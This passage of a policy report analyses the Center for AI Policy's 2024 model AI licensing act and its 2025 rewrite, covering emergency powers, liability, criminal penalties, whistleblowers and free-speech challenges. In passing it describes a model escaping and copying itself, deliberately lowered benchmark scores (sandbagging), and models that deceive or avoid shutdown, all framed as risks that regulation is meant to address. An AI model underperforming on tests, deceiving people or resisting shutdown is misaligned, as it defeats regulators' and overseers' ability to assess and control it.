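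Mowshowitz defends the emergency powers by arguing that a President facing an imminent catastrophe would act anyway. He thinks the government can already, in practice, shut down a sufficiently dangerous AI project, and he would rather Congress put that power into law than have officials use it under another name. He asks critics what they would want the President to do instead, and whether asking Congress for a new law would be fast enough. One of his readers imagined the government firing missiles into Google's data centres and arguing about the legality afterwards. A written list of powers at least gives officials milder options, such as suspending a permit.

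The legal part of this defence is strong. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because Congress had not authorized it. A President who seized a data centre today could face the same objection. An article in Lawfare examines a milder power, making companies submit their models for vetting, and finds even that hard to assess. It considers three national security laws and dismisses two fairly easily, leaving the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards military needs.

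CAIP's 2025 edition also includes emergency powers. Under the federal bill of July 2026, a private assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it for a possible emergency order, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

But Mowshowitz's argument justifies some emergency power, not every power in CAIP's draft. The listed measures already cover everything the government would need to do in the escape scenario, so the residual clause adds little except room for abuse. CAIP could have deleted it and required the government to defend each order before a judge within a week or two. The orders could have stayed in force until the hearing, so the companies would have had to shut down the copies without waiting for a ruling.

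## Civil liability, crimes and whistleblower protection

An emergency order might stop a runaway model but would not compensate the people the model had already harmed, so section 14 of the act let them sue the developer. Section 15 set prison terms for breaking the permit rules or defying an emergency order, and section 17 protected people who reported problems.

### What victims could claim

In an ordinary American negligence case, the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable harm. That is difficult with a frontier model, because experts disagree about what reasonable care in training looks like and the company holds most of the evidence. Section 14 made nearly every step easier for the victim. The table explains its rules, as listed by Mowshowitz.

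| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers must take reasonable precautions to avoid harming others |
| Strict liability | A developer pays for harm even if it was careful |
| Bona fide error | An honest mistake can excuse a developer |
| Joint and several liability | A victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible |
| Private right of action | Injured people can sue |
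| Public right of action | The government can sue |
| Punitive damages | A court can award more than the victim lost, to punish the defendant |
| No open-source defence | Giving a model away does not excuse its developer |
| No defence of unforeseeable misalignment | A developer cannot escape by showing that nobody could have predicted the system's unintended behaviour |

The duty of care would have supplemented strict liability in two ways. Victims would not have needed to prove carelessness under the strict rule, but doing so would have helped those who wanted punitive damages. The duty would also have covered any harm that fell outside the strict rule.

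American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, which can hurt bystanders however careful the operator is. Two months after CAIP released the act, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, proposed the same treatment for advanced AI in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). The institute's model state bill of July 2026 classifies the development, training and release of frontier models as abnormally dangerous, but imposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

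The exception for bona fide error could have undone much of CAIP's strict liability rule. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a debt collector avoids liability by proving that a violation was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. If courts had read CAIP's exception the same way, a careful developer could have avoided liability too, and the rule would have been close to a negligence standard with the burden of proof on the developer.

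That reading would conflict with the rule on misalignment, because most misalignment accidents are unintended and many would happen despite sensible procedures. A court would more likely have limited the exception to small compliance mistakes, such as naming the wrong data centre in a training plan. CAIP could have avoided the problem by defining the phrase.

The misalignment rule itself is easier to defend. If developers could escape liability by showing that they didn't expect what a model did, the company that tested its model least would have the best defence, since it would know least about what the model might do. A developer that has to pay for unforeseeable harm will also decide more carefully whether to train a model at all, which answers the usual objection that nobody can take precautions against something unforeseeable. The Future of Life Institute's bill likewise rules out the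 defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

The open-source rule would have mattered most when someone else altered or ran the model. A developer that publishes its weights can usually argue that any harm is the fault of whoever misused them. Under the act, the developer could not have used openness as a defense. A victim would still have had to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult after several other people have modified it. The Future of Life Institute limits its open-weight rule to reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release. Mowshowitz reports no such limits in CAIP's draft.

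### Dividing a $2 billion loss

Suppose a small company makes a plug-in that lets a frontier model operate industrial equipment. A fault in the plug-in and unexpected behaviour by the model together cause $2 billion of damage. The plug-in maker has $50 million, while the model's developer can pay any amount. A court finds the plug-in maker 70 percent responsible and the developer 30 percent.

| | Each pays only its own share | Joint and several liability |
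|---|---|---|
| Plug-in maker pays | $50 million | $50 million |
| Developer pays | $600 million | $1.95 billion |
| Victims go without | $1.35 billion | Nothing |

Under joint and several liability, the developer pays $1.35 billion more than its share. It can normally sue the plug-in maker for the difference, but the plug-in maker has no money left. Either the developer or the victims must absorb that loss, and the developer is the better choice because it could have inspected the plug-in, restricted what the model did through it, or required its maker to buy insurance. However, developers might refuse to work with small companies that cannot afford much insurance.

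A developer could also try to pass the loss on by contract. If its partner were a bank with $10 billion instead of a company with $50 million, the developer could require the bank to promise to cover any damages as a condition of using the model. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress adopt joint and several liability for harms involving AI and consider limiting powerful developers' use of such promises. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void them. It also exempts companies that build on a frontier model, so the developer in the example would probably owe the full $2 billion if the damage counted as catastrophic.

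The dispute has changed little since 2024. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between strict liability and negligence as a core question, and notes that a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customized an agent and the user who gave it a task might all share the blame. Under CAIP's rule, a victim could have collected damages before the defendants settled their shares.

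### Harm too large to pay for

Lawsuits are a poor safeguard against the disasters that most worried CAIP. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. No AI company could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, and no insurer would cover one, so a developer has little financial reason to worry about losses beyond its own bankruptcy.

An essay in Noema argues that courts should hold developers liable for creating uninsurable risks, and that the best opportunity to do so is when a system causes a smaller harm associated with a larger danger. Punitive damages are a natural way to do this. Suppose an incident causes $200 million of damage and reveals that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster was $1 billion, so a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $200 million.

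The Constitution limits the punitive damages a court could award under this approach. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. The award in the example is five times the loss and might be upheld. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 1,000, the same calculation would give an award of 50 times the loss, which probably would not be upheld. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and nothing in Mowshowitz's summary suggests that CAIP relaxed that condition.

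A Lawfare article on tort law concludes that lawsuits have an important but subsidiary role in governing frontier AI. CAIP's draft was consistent with that view, since it relied on permits to prevent disasters and let the agency require insurance. Mowshowitz supports strict civil liability in principle, but thought CAIP had set it as high as it could "within the range of sanity" and suspected this was too high. He expected a compromise, as is normal with model bills.

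### Crimes and prison terms

The act divided its main crimes into felonies, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, and misdemeanors, punishable by six months to a year. The table follows Mowshowitz's account.

| Conduct | Mental state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an emergency order and failing to take available steps to comply | Defiance of the order | 10 to 25 years |
| Training after the agency refuses a permit | Going ahead despite the refusal | 10 to 25 years |
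| Breaking the conditions of a permit | Knowing | 10 to 25 years |
| Making a false statement in an application | Knowing | 10 to 25 years |
| Promising safety precautions without meaning to take them | Fraudulent | 10 to 25 years |
| Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | None stated | Six months to a year, plus fines |
| Failing to meet a requirement | Reckless | Six months to a year, plus fines |
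| Submitting an incomplete or misleading application | Knowing | Six months to a year, plus fines |
| Lowering a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny | Intentional | Six months to a year, plus fines |

A person acts recklessly by ignoring a serious risk they know about. To convict someone of a felony, prosecutors would generally have had to prove more than recklessness, either knowledge or open defiance. Mowshowitz considered this an important safeguard and guessed that only people who deserved prison would fear it. He conceded that an engineer who disregards a permit condition may not deserve ten years in prison, and hoped that prosecutors would pursue the bosses instead.

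Ten years would have been severe if it was a true minimum, because a judge could not have given a shorter sentence for a minor breach. By comparison, the general federal law against lying to the government has a maximum of five years in most cases. The upper end of CAIP's range is less unusual, since someone who deliberately breaks US export controls, for example by smuggling AI chips abroad, can get up to 20 years.

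The draft's fines are harder to assess, because neither Mowshowitz nor Chilson gives any amounts. Chilson wrote in Reason that the agency would impose fines itself, so some were probably administrative penalties that did not require a criminal conviction. If the act set no amount for a criminal fine, general federal law would have applied. For a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year, that law normally allows fines of up to $100,000 for a person and $200,000 for a company. The company limit is a small sum for a frontier developer, but the fine can reach twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

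The first misdemeanor is also broad. Read literally, its ban on "using" a frontier model without a permit could cover an office worker who asks an unlicensed chatbot to draft a letter. Courts usually assume Congress meant to punish only people who knew the relevant facts. That would have protected most customers, but CAIP could easily have limited the offence to developers and distributors.

### Why a developer might never apply

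Mowshowitz noticed that a developer who never applied for a permit seemed to commit a misdemeanor, while one who went ahead after being refused a permit committed a felony. He disliked the incentive this created.

The penalties could give some developers a strong incentive not to apply. Suppose a developer will train its model whatever the agency decides, and will be convicted if it does so without approval. If it never applies, its managers face at most one year in prison. If it applies, they face at least ten years after a refusal and nothing after an approval. With a 40 percent chance of refusal, the expected sentence for applying is at least four years. Not applying gives a shorter expected sentence whenever the chance of refusal is above 10 percent, and few applicants could have been confident of better odds before the agency wrote its scoring rules. Applying would also have drawn the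 agency's attention to the developer.

There is a reasonable argument for punishing the refused developer more, because it knows that officials examined its plans and rejected them. A developer that never applied may have honestly believed that its model was not "very near" the frontier. The act's vague definition would have made such mistakes common, and a ten-year sentence for one would be unjust.

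But this argument supports leniency only for developers who did not know they needed a permit. Mowshowitz saw no reason to be lenient with someone who knowingly improves a frontier model without a permit, though he thought merely using one was different. CAIP could have closed most of the gap by making it a felony to train or improve a model while knowing that the law required a permit.

Other parts of the act would have narrowed the gap in practice. To hide a large training run, a developer would probably have had to leave its chips out of the federal registry, which was a separate crime. Ignoring an emergency order to stop would have been a felony. These measures would have worked only if the agency found the project.

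### Faked benchmark scores

The Act would have required developers to halt training when a medium-concern model scored 80 percent or more in a monthly test. A developer whose model would have scored 85 percent could have made it score 75, for instance by training it to answer some questions wrongly, and continued the run without a permit. The developer would have risked at most a year in prison.

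Mowshowitz rightly thought that faking a score had to be a felony, because it amounts to lying on an application and may be worse. A panel of officials reviewing a false application can still ask questions and order its own tests, but a faked score means there is no application to review, and the agency goes on treating a potentially dangerous model as one that needs only registration.

The main argument for a lighter penalty is that scores depend on how hard the testers try. A weak prompt or a short time limit can lower a score without dishonesty, and a frightened developer might waste effort on maximizing every score. The requirement of intent already deals with most of that problem. It also means that if a model performed badly on purpose without instruction from its developer, nobody would have committed this crime.

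The penalties for misleading applications have a similar weakness. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a test of bioweapons knowledge in March and 70 percent in May. A developer that reports 40 percent as the May score commits a felony by making a false statement. A developer that reports only the March score commits a misdemeanor by submitting an incomplete application, although it misleads the panel in much the same way. Mowshowitz was unsure how to draw this line. The general federal law on false statements treats lying and deliberately concealing an important fact as equally serious, and prosecutors could have used it to seek up to five years in prison for some of the conduct that CAIP made a misdemeanor.

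### Too harsh or too light

Chilson complained in Reason that the act could turn many people into criminals, from truckers without the right chip form to agency employees who refused their duties. Green-Lowe disputed other parts of Chilson's article but did not mention the criminal penalties.

Two sympathetic readers objected instead that some penalties were too light. Robins worried about "relatively light punishments" for some violations that could prove pivotal, and a commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's review, wrote that some penalties "seemed too weak".

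Both sides have a point, because the act was too harsh on minor paperwork violations and too lenient on some serious deception. A civil fine would have been enough for a trucking company that forgot a form. A developer that fakes a benchmark score deserves a felony charge, but the act's penalties would have done less to deter that than to deter minor breaches of permit conditions.

### Whistleblower protection

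Many of these crimes would have been hard to prove without help from inside the company. An inspector can count chips, but usually only an insider knows whether a low score was deliberate or whether managers ever meant to keep a safety promise.

CAIP's press statement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes section 17 as protection for "reporting concerns or violations". The inclusion of "concerns" matters because an engineer might believe that a model scoring 78 percent is much more dangerous than its score suggests, even though the developer has broken no rule. A law that covered only violations would not protect that engineer. No general federal law protects private employees who report a danger that is legal.

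Neither the press statement nor Mowshowitz's review, which briefly approves of the whistleblower section, explains whom the section covered or what a whistleblower could recover after being fired. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, examined both questions in its comments on a later federal bill, which protects current and former employees and independent contractors and offers double back pay. AIWI wants that bill to cover everyone with access to a system under a written agreement, and to add fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for organizations that break the law. Wider coverage would have been especially useful under CAIP's act, because the agency could require outside audits and penetration tests, and the people doing that work might be the first to find a problem.

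The long prison terms could also have discouraged people from reporting violations. An engineer who helped prepare a false application might face ten years or more in prison, and protection against dismissal would be little comfort. Prosecutors can offer immunity case by case, but guaranteeing it in the statute would have been more reassuring.

Whistleblower protection was one of the easier parts of the act to pass separately because it did not require a new agency or a permit system. In July 2024, CAIP made it one of three main requests to Congress, along with cybersecurity standards and emergency preparedness, in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024).

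## How the act was received in 2024

Few people reacted publicly to the act. Most of those who did were policy analysts and bloggers, writing soon after its formal release on April 9, 2024. No trade association, AI company or law professor appears to have published a statement that named the act.

### Press coverage and the missing sponsor

Politico Pro, a subscription policy news service, covered the act on the day of its release and reported that it had no sponsor in Congress. CAIP had registered its first lobbyist the previous December. Green-Lowe said the group had held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill to discuss the act and four briefings for congressional staff.

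Most offices that agree to meet an advocate are not looking for a bill to lead, so finding no sponsor in 80 meetings is not as poor a result as it looks. When Akash met staffers in 2023, only about a tenth of the offices were thinking of leading or helping to lead a bill. At that rate, the 80 meetings would have reached about eight such offices at most, and CAIP was asking them to back a licensing agency, prison terms and emergency powers all at once.

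One reader of the Politico report, who was sympathetic to AI safety work, worried that publicizing a bill without backers would make the field look bad and push politicians away from regulation. The reader still thought CAIP had acted with integrity.

By early July Chilson had attacked the act in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Green-Lowe replied on July 8, urging Congress to pass the act "swiftly". The California Senate had already passed SB 1047, a state bill on frontier AI, but CAIP's act still had no sponsor in Congress.

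Industry was probably silent on the act because it had no sponsor. Companies had little reason to spend money or goodwill fighting a draft that no committee was considering, and SB 1047 was a real threat in the same months. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call the California bill the most prominent American proposal for regulating AI at the model level.

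In March 2024 the Commerce Department was collecting comments on models with published weights, and several groups raised free speech. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the department that the First Amendment might limit its options (CDT 2024). The Abundance Institute, the think tank where Chilson works, argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the amendment restricts the government's ability to limit the publication and use of open models. Neither comment was a response to CAIP's draft.

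### Chilson and Johnson

Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission according to his biography in Reason, first criticized the act on social media on the day of its release. He called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. He said it should "SLAM the Overton window shut", meaning it should make politicians less willing to consider such ideas. He described the new agency as a jobs programme for "doomers who want to regulate math". Mowshowitz was impatient with the slogans but gave Chilson credit for quoting the text he objected to.

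In Reason, Chilson also presented the act and SB 1047 as products of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar. Some effective altruists believe a potential future life matters about as much as a living person's. Chilson reasoned that people with this view will treat even a small chance of extinction as enormously bad, and so will accept almost any government power that might reduce it. He linked the bills' backers to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster who funded effective altruist causes.

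Chilson was right that fear of extinction motivated CAIP, as Larsen had said openly in 2023. But a voter who doesn't care about distant generations can still want protection from an engineered pandemic, and Bankman-Fried's crimes have no bearing on whether permits would work. Chilson made a better argument about power, that the act combined vague standards with weak checks on the people applying them. That criticism holds whatever CAIP's motives were.

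The commentator Jeremiah Johnson claimed that the draft was so incompetent it would hurt the cause of regulation. Mowshowitz, who paraphrases Johnson without quoting him, suspected that Johnson hoped people would believe the claim and so make it true. To test the claim, Mowshowitz consulted his political acquaintance, who praised the drafting.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the review made the criticism much more specifically. They valued some of the draft's ideas but counted at least 50 measures that no federal law had tried before, and thought enacting them would almost certainly do more harm than good. The commenter compared CAIP to a novice baker who invents a whole recipe, gets a mess and cannot tell what caused it, when changing one or two ingredients would have made it possible to learn from the result.

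The wrong cross-references in the draft support this commenter's view more than Johnson's, since they show that an ambitious text was written hastily. Another commenter defended CAIP for writing the law it wanted, so that Congress would have a serious bill ready if a disaster suddenly created the will to pass one. That is a sensible use for model legislation, but it makes the untested provisions more worrying, because Congress would have little time to find the mistakes before passing the bill.

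### What the law on prior restraint forbids

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the act an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz, who quoted him, complained that libertarian critics "cry wolf" about every bill, but did not discuss whether this one was constitutional. He wanted a critic who would say which bills a court would really reject, preferably with probabilities.

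A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. Courts distrust it because the public never sees what the government suppressed and so cannot judge whether the government was right. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how the rule against prior restraints might apply to AI licensing in general. They begin with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court said that the chief purpose of guaranteeing a free press was to prevent such restraints.

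National security alone does not justify a prior restraint. In 1971 the Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a restraint only if publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

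A licence requirement can be a prior restraint too. If people need a permit to march, an official who dislikes their cause can refuse the permit or never decide on the application. Courts therefore uphold a licence requirement for speech only if it includes safeguards against abuse.

Duffield did not explain his reasoning, but the argument would have three premises. The first is that training, publishing or selling access to a model is a form of speech. The second is that the act made it a crime to do any of these with a high-concern system without an official's prior approval. The third is that the act lacked the safeguards that courts require for such a licence. The second premise is plainly true, so the argument depends on whether these activities are speech and whether the act's safeguards were adequate.

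### The cases on computer code

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government restricted the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, but the State Department required a licence and refused to give him one. A district court ruled in his favour, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed. The panel held that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations.

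The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, but other judges have borrowed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, while allowing the government to regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted the program's function rather than any message.

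Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even a skilled engineer cannot read weights, which are mainly used to tell a computer what to do. Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote the essay in response to a comment that CDT and Mozilla had led in the Commerce Department's consultation, and published it five days before CAIP released the act.

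He also borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another legal scholar, to argue that weights are not speech merely because they contain information. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover everything, since every object conveys information about itself.

Mark and Scher agree about weights but expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the Ninth Circuit denied it protection in *Bernstein*. Rozenshtein's account is more careful, because the panel expressly left open whether object code is protected. In *Securing the Weights* (April 2026), Trevino and Nikolich were still examining whether weights count as protected expression.

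### Outputs and the people who read them

The better free-speech argument concerns what a model produces. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because no protected speaker is communicating, though rules on tools that help people speak still face a weaker form of review. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) goes further, arguing that a model's output is not speech because the model intends nothing, and that users therefore have no speech right to receive it.

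Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead from American readers' right to encounter ideas from any source, which the Supreme Court applied in 1965 to foreign propaganda sent through the mail. Barthold also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court treated social media companies' choices about what to show as expressive. Barthold argues that a developer makes similar choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails.

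Barthold is more persuasive about readers than Atkinson and colleagues are. People use chatbots to learn about politics and write letters to newspapers, and a government that could ban answers it disliked would have a powerful censorship tool. Rozenshtein partly accepts this argument. The government could not ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code, and restrictions on weights might likewise violate the rights of a model's users. He thinks this rarely matters because most people use closed models through the internet and do not need the weights. That reply would not have fully protected CAIP's act, because the act required a deployment permit for closed models too. If the agency had refused one, nobody outside the company could lawfully have used the model.

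The objection was stronger against some permits than others. Buying chips is not speech, so the hardware permit was safe from it. Training is mostly conduct, though the agency might have faced the objection if it had demanded changes to the opinions in a model's output. The objection was stronger against the permits for weights and deployment, because those controlled what developers could publish and what the public could read.

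### Licensing dangerous conduct

Defenders of licensing usually argue that the government is regulating what a product can do. Drug companies, for example, need approval before they sell a medicine, even though they also publish research about it. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a case that Mark and Scher cite, the Second Circuit upheld a registration requirement for sellers of software that signalled when to trade. Customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically, which made the program more like a machine than like advice.

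If a court sees a rule as content-neutral, the government has to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. Highway safety and energy conservation have qualified as important interests, so preventing an AI catastrophe should too. Many of the act's criteria look neutral. For example, an agency can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer without considering the views expressed in the model's output.

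Other criteria are harder to separate from content. A language model acts mainly by producing text, and a test for help with bioweapons checks whether that text contains certain information. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive even that standard. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations. The government did not have to prove that those organizations were about to attack the United States.

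*Holder* helps most with bioweapons, because that danger resembles others courts already know. Judges might be less willing to accept a forecast that a model will escape human control. The act also risked accidental censorship, because safety training can change a model's political leanings in ways its developer did not intend. The act asked for evidence that a model was "robustly aligned", and a partisan Administrator could have interpreted that phrase to rule out answers the government disliked.

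Mark and Scher list four safeguards for a licence that restricts speech. The list is a useful test of CAIP's draft, although they do not discuss it.

| Safeguard | RAAIA, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval | Weak: the agency would write the scoring rules and could consider reputation |
| A prompt decision | Partly met: 60 days, but the draft allowed for staff shortages |
| Review by a court | Met: a company could sue after losing before the appeal board |
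| The government must justify a refusal | Apparently not met: the applicant had to earn a passing score |

The last gap may matter less than it seems. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), three justices thought a city did not need to carry this burden when it licensed businesses, because an applicant with money at stake will go to court anyway. The missing standards are a bigger problem. Mark and Scher say that a content-neutral scheme does not need these safeguards, but in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) the Supreme Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. A score for "reputation" would probably not meet that requirement.

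The act's emergency powers were also open to legal challenge. They let the President order a moratorium for up to a year, and Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium comes much closer to a classic prior restraint than a permit system does. The government could defend a short halt during a real emergency more easily than a long one based on a general fear of AI.

Duffield was therefore right that the act raised a serious constitutional problem, but "abjectly unconstitutional" was far too strong. A court would probably have upheld the hardware permit and much of the training permit, while the restriction on publishing weights would have been a close call. He was also wrong to call the system unprecedented, because the encryption rules had required a government licence to publish software. Those rules do support his constitutional objection, though, since Bernstein won his challenge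 to them.

The dispute became practical in 2026. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* reports that the White House ordered Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model and considered making developers ask permission before releasing any highly capable new one. The Cato Institute objected that export controls on AI models can do more damage to free speech than government pressure over particular statements. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating companies instead of models, now thinks the most important legal questions in AI all concern the First Amendment. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he asks who besides the AI labs could bring a First Amendment case, and expects national security to make it difficult.

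### The safety advocates

Mowshowitz wrote the most thorough public analysis of the act, which he called "forceful, flawed and thoughtful". He summarized it as eleven core ideas and gave his position on each.

| His view | Core ideas |
|---|---|
| Strongly agrees | Monitor hardware, training, weights and deployment; increase oversight as capabilities pass thresholds; require permits and precautions for dangerous models; stop where nobody knows how to proceed safely; update the rules regularly; punish knowing defiance; protect whistleblowers |
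| Agrees, if set at the right level | Strict civil liability |
| Less confident, but knows of nothing better | Broad discretion for the agency; emergency powers |
| Undecided | A new agency instead of an office in an existing one |

His main reservation was about cost. He expected that effective safety rules would eventually have to be expensive, but thought they did not have to be yet and that asking for too much too soon would backfire.

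Mowshowitz concluded that the critics objected because the draft was well designed to do something they opposed. That fits some of them, and he says himself that anyone who sees little catastrophic risk in future AI should oppose every version of the bill. But someone can take the risk seriously and still reject this version, as the commenter who counted 50 untested measures may have done. Mowshowitz also thought the chances of such a framework becoming law had risen considerably, but three months later the act was no closer to a vote.

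Robins, the only person to answer Mowshowitz's request on Twitter for readers, said it would be a "huge win" if Congress took the draft as a starting point, but doubted that Congress would. Robins worried about officials who did not embrace the act's spirit, but admitted that any such law would probably share this weakness because so much of the necessary research and rulemaking had yet to happen. An agency with enough power to respond to unknown dangers could also misuse that power, and Robins doubted that anyone could entirely avoid the potential for overreach.

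This is close to Chilson's complaint, since both noticed that the act depended on who ran the agency. But Chilson feared a zealous Administrator, while Robins was more afraid of an indifferent one.

### The rest of the world

The LessWrong commenter who asked for a diplomatic plan argued that if AI might cause human extinction, a law that binds only American developers leaves everyone exposed to a mistake made elsewhere. If AI poses no such risk, the commenter added, the United States probably does not need the agency. The commenter pointed out that France built a successful nuclear power industry without America's nuclear regulator, and that researchers can move experiments on dangerous viruses abroad when one country restricts them.

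Another reader replied that other governments often copy American policy. The first commenter did not expect hostile countries such as North Korea to do so.

The dilemma is too simple, because a national law can reduce a global risk without removing it. In 2024 the best-known frontier developers were American, and slowing them would also have slowed the competitors who learned from their work. But the delay might have been short. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that other frontier companies, including DeepSeek in China, soon copied the approach.

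CAIP's omission makes more sense given the Gladstone plan, which dealt with domestic law and international agreements separately. CAIP's draft matched only the domestic part. The April release did not mention the plan, so new readers saw a national licensing law with no sign of the diplomacy meant to accompany it.

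## The 2025 rewrite and the closing of the Center for AI Policy

On July 24, 2024, sixteen days after Green-Lowe urged Congress to pass the act, the Center for AI Policy published an action plan that asked for much less. Congress had party conventions, an election and few working days ahead of it, and CAIP accepted that major legislation would be hard to pass that year. The plan contained three short proposals:

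- cybersecurity standards for AI companies, written into law
- a duty to prepare for AI emergencies, including ones that are not yet possible
- stronger protection for whistleblowers, possibly with payment for pointing out risks, while respecting trade secrets

CAIP continued to promote the full act, but its arguments had changed. In 2023 the group had set out to tell policymakers plainly that extinction risk was the reason for its proposals. When it introduced the action plan, however, it cited deepfakes, election integrity and fraud, and did not mention extinction.

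CAIP was more direct in its next plan, released on January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) warned of engineered viruses, attacks on hospitals and models that deceive people or avoid being shut down. It asked Congress to protect AI employees who report a broken law, a broken safety promise or a model that could cause critical harm. It also called for developers of the most powerful models to write safety plans and share them with the government. Ideally, it added, outsiders would routinely audit whether the companies followed those plans.

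Seven weeks later, audits had become CAIP's main demand. When the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI plan, CAIP recommended compulsory third-party audits of advanced AI systems on national security grounds (Center for AI Policy, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits*, 2025). On April 29, 2025, CAIP released a new model law built around such audits, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (RAIA).

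### The two editions compared

Green-Lowe called the new edition more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. By then, Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. In the table, the information on the 2025 edition comes from CAIP's own descriptions, and the information on the 2024 edition comes mainly from Mowshowitz's review.

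| Subject | RAAIA, 2024 | RAIA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates a system | Panels of three officials, advised by private experts | Independent private auditors, whose work a federal office reviews |
| What the agency may block | Hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment | Deployment |
| Scope | Oversight from 10²⁴ FLOP, with permits for high-concern systems | General-purpose AI from developers that spend at least $1 billion on training |
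| Hardware rules | A form for every sale or movement of a high-performance chip | Security and customer checks at the largest data centres; reports from wholesalers that sell 100 or more AI chips in a quarter |
| Liability | Strict liability, with a private right to sue | A standard of care; private suits only for groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
| Emergency powers | Two months for the Administrator alone, up to a year for the President | Set procedures, with compensation for innocent parties |

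The biggest change in the 2025 edition was to the act's scope, as the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) exempted narrow AI and any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. At the price Clark estimated in 2024, $1 billion would buy 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the threshold for oversight in the 2024 act. Grok-3, one of the largest models of early 2025, used less than half that much compute. If the limit applied to each model separately, the new edition may have covered nobody when CAIP released it. If it applied to a company's total training spending, it could have covered a few leading laboratories. CAIP's press statement refers to what developers spend, which suggests a company total, but Green-Lowe also wrote of audits for "billion-dollar AI models".

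Either way, the higher limit addressed the complaint that the 2024 act would burden companies far behind the leaders. It also created a gap in coverage that would have widened as training became cheaper. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI cites, a model that cost $1 billion to train when the law passed might have cost between $36 million and $310 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

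CAIP expected this problem and let the Administrator change the technical thresholds by rule. The power covered the definitions of a "high-compute AI developer", a "high-performance AI chip" and a "major AI hardware cluster", and the text listed better algorithms as a reason to use it. Green-Lowe later quoted the clause to a critic who had apparently missed it. Its stated purpose was to ensure that the definitions "continue to adequately protect" against major security risks. That resembles the wording of the 2024 act's yearly review, which Mowshowitz had criticized because it could only tighten the rules. But the new clause gave the Administrator a general power to "update or modify" thresholds, which could be used to loosen the rules as well as tighten them.

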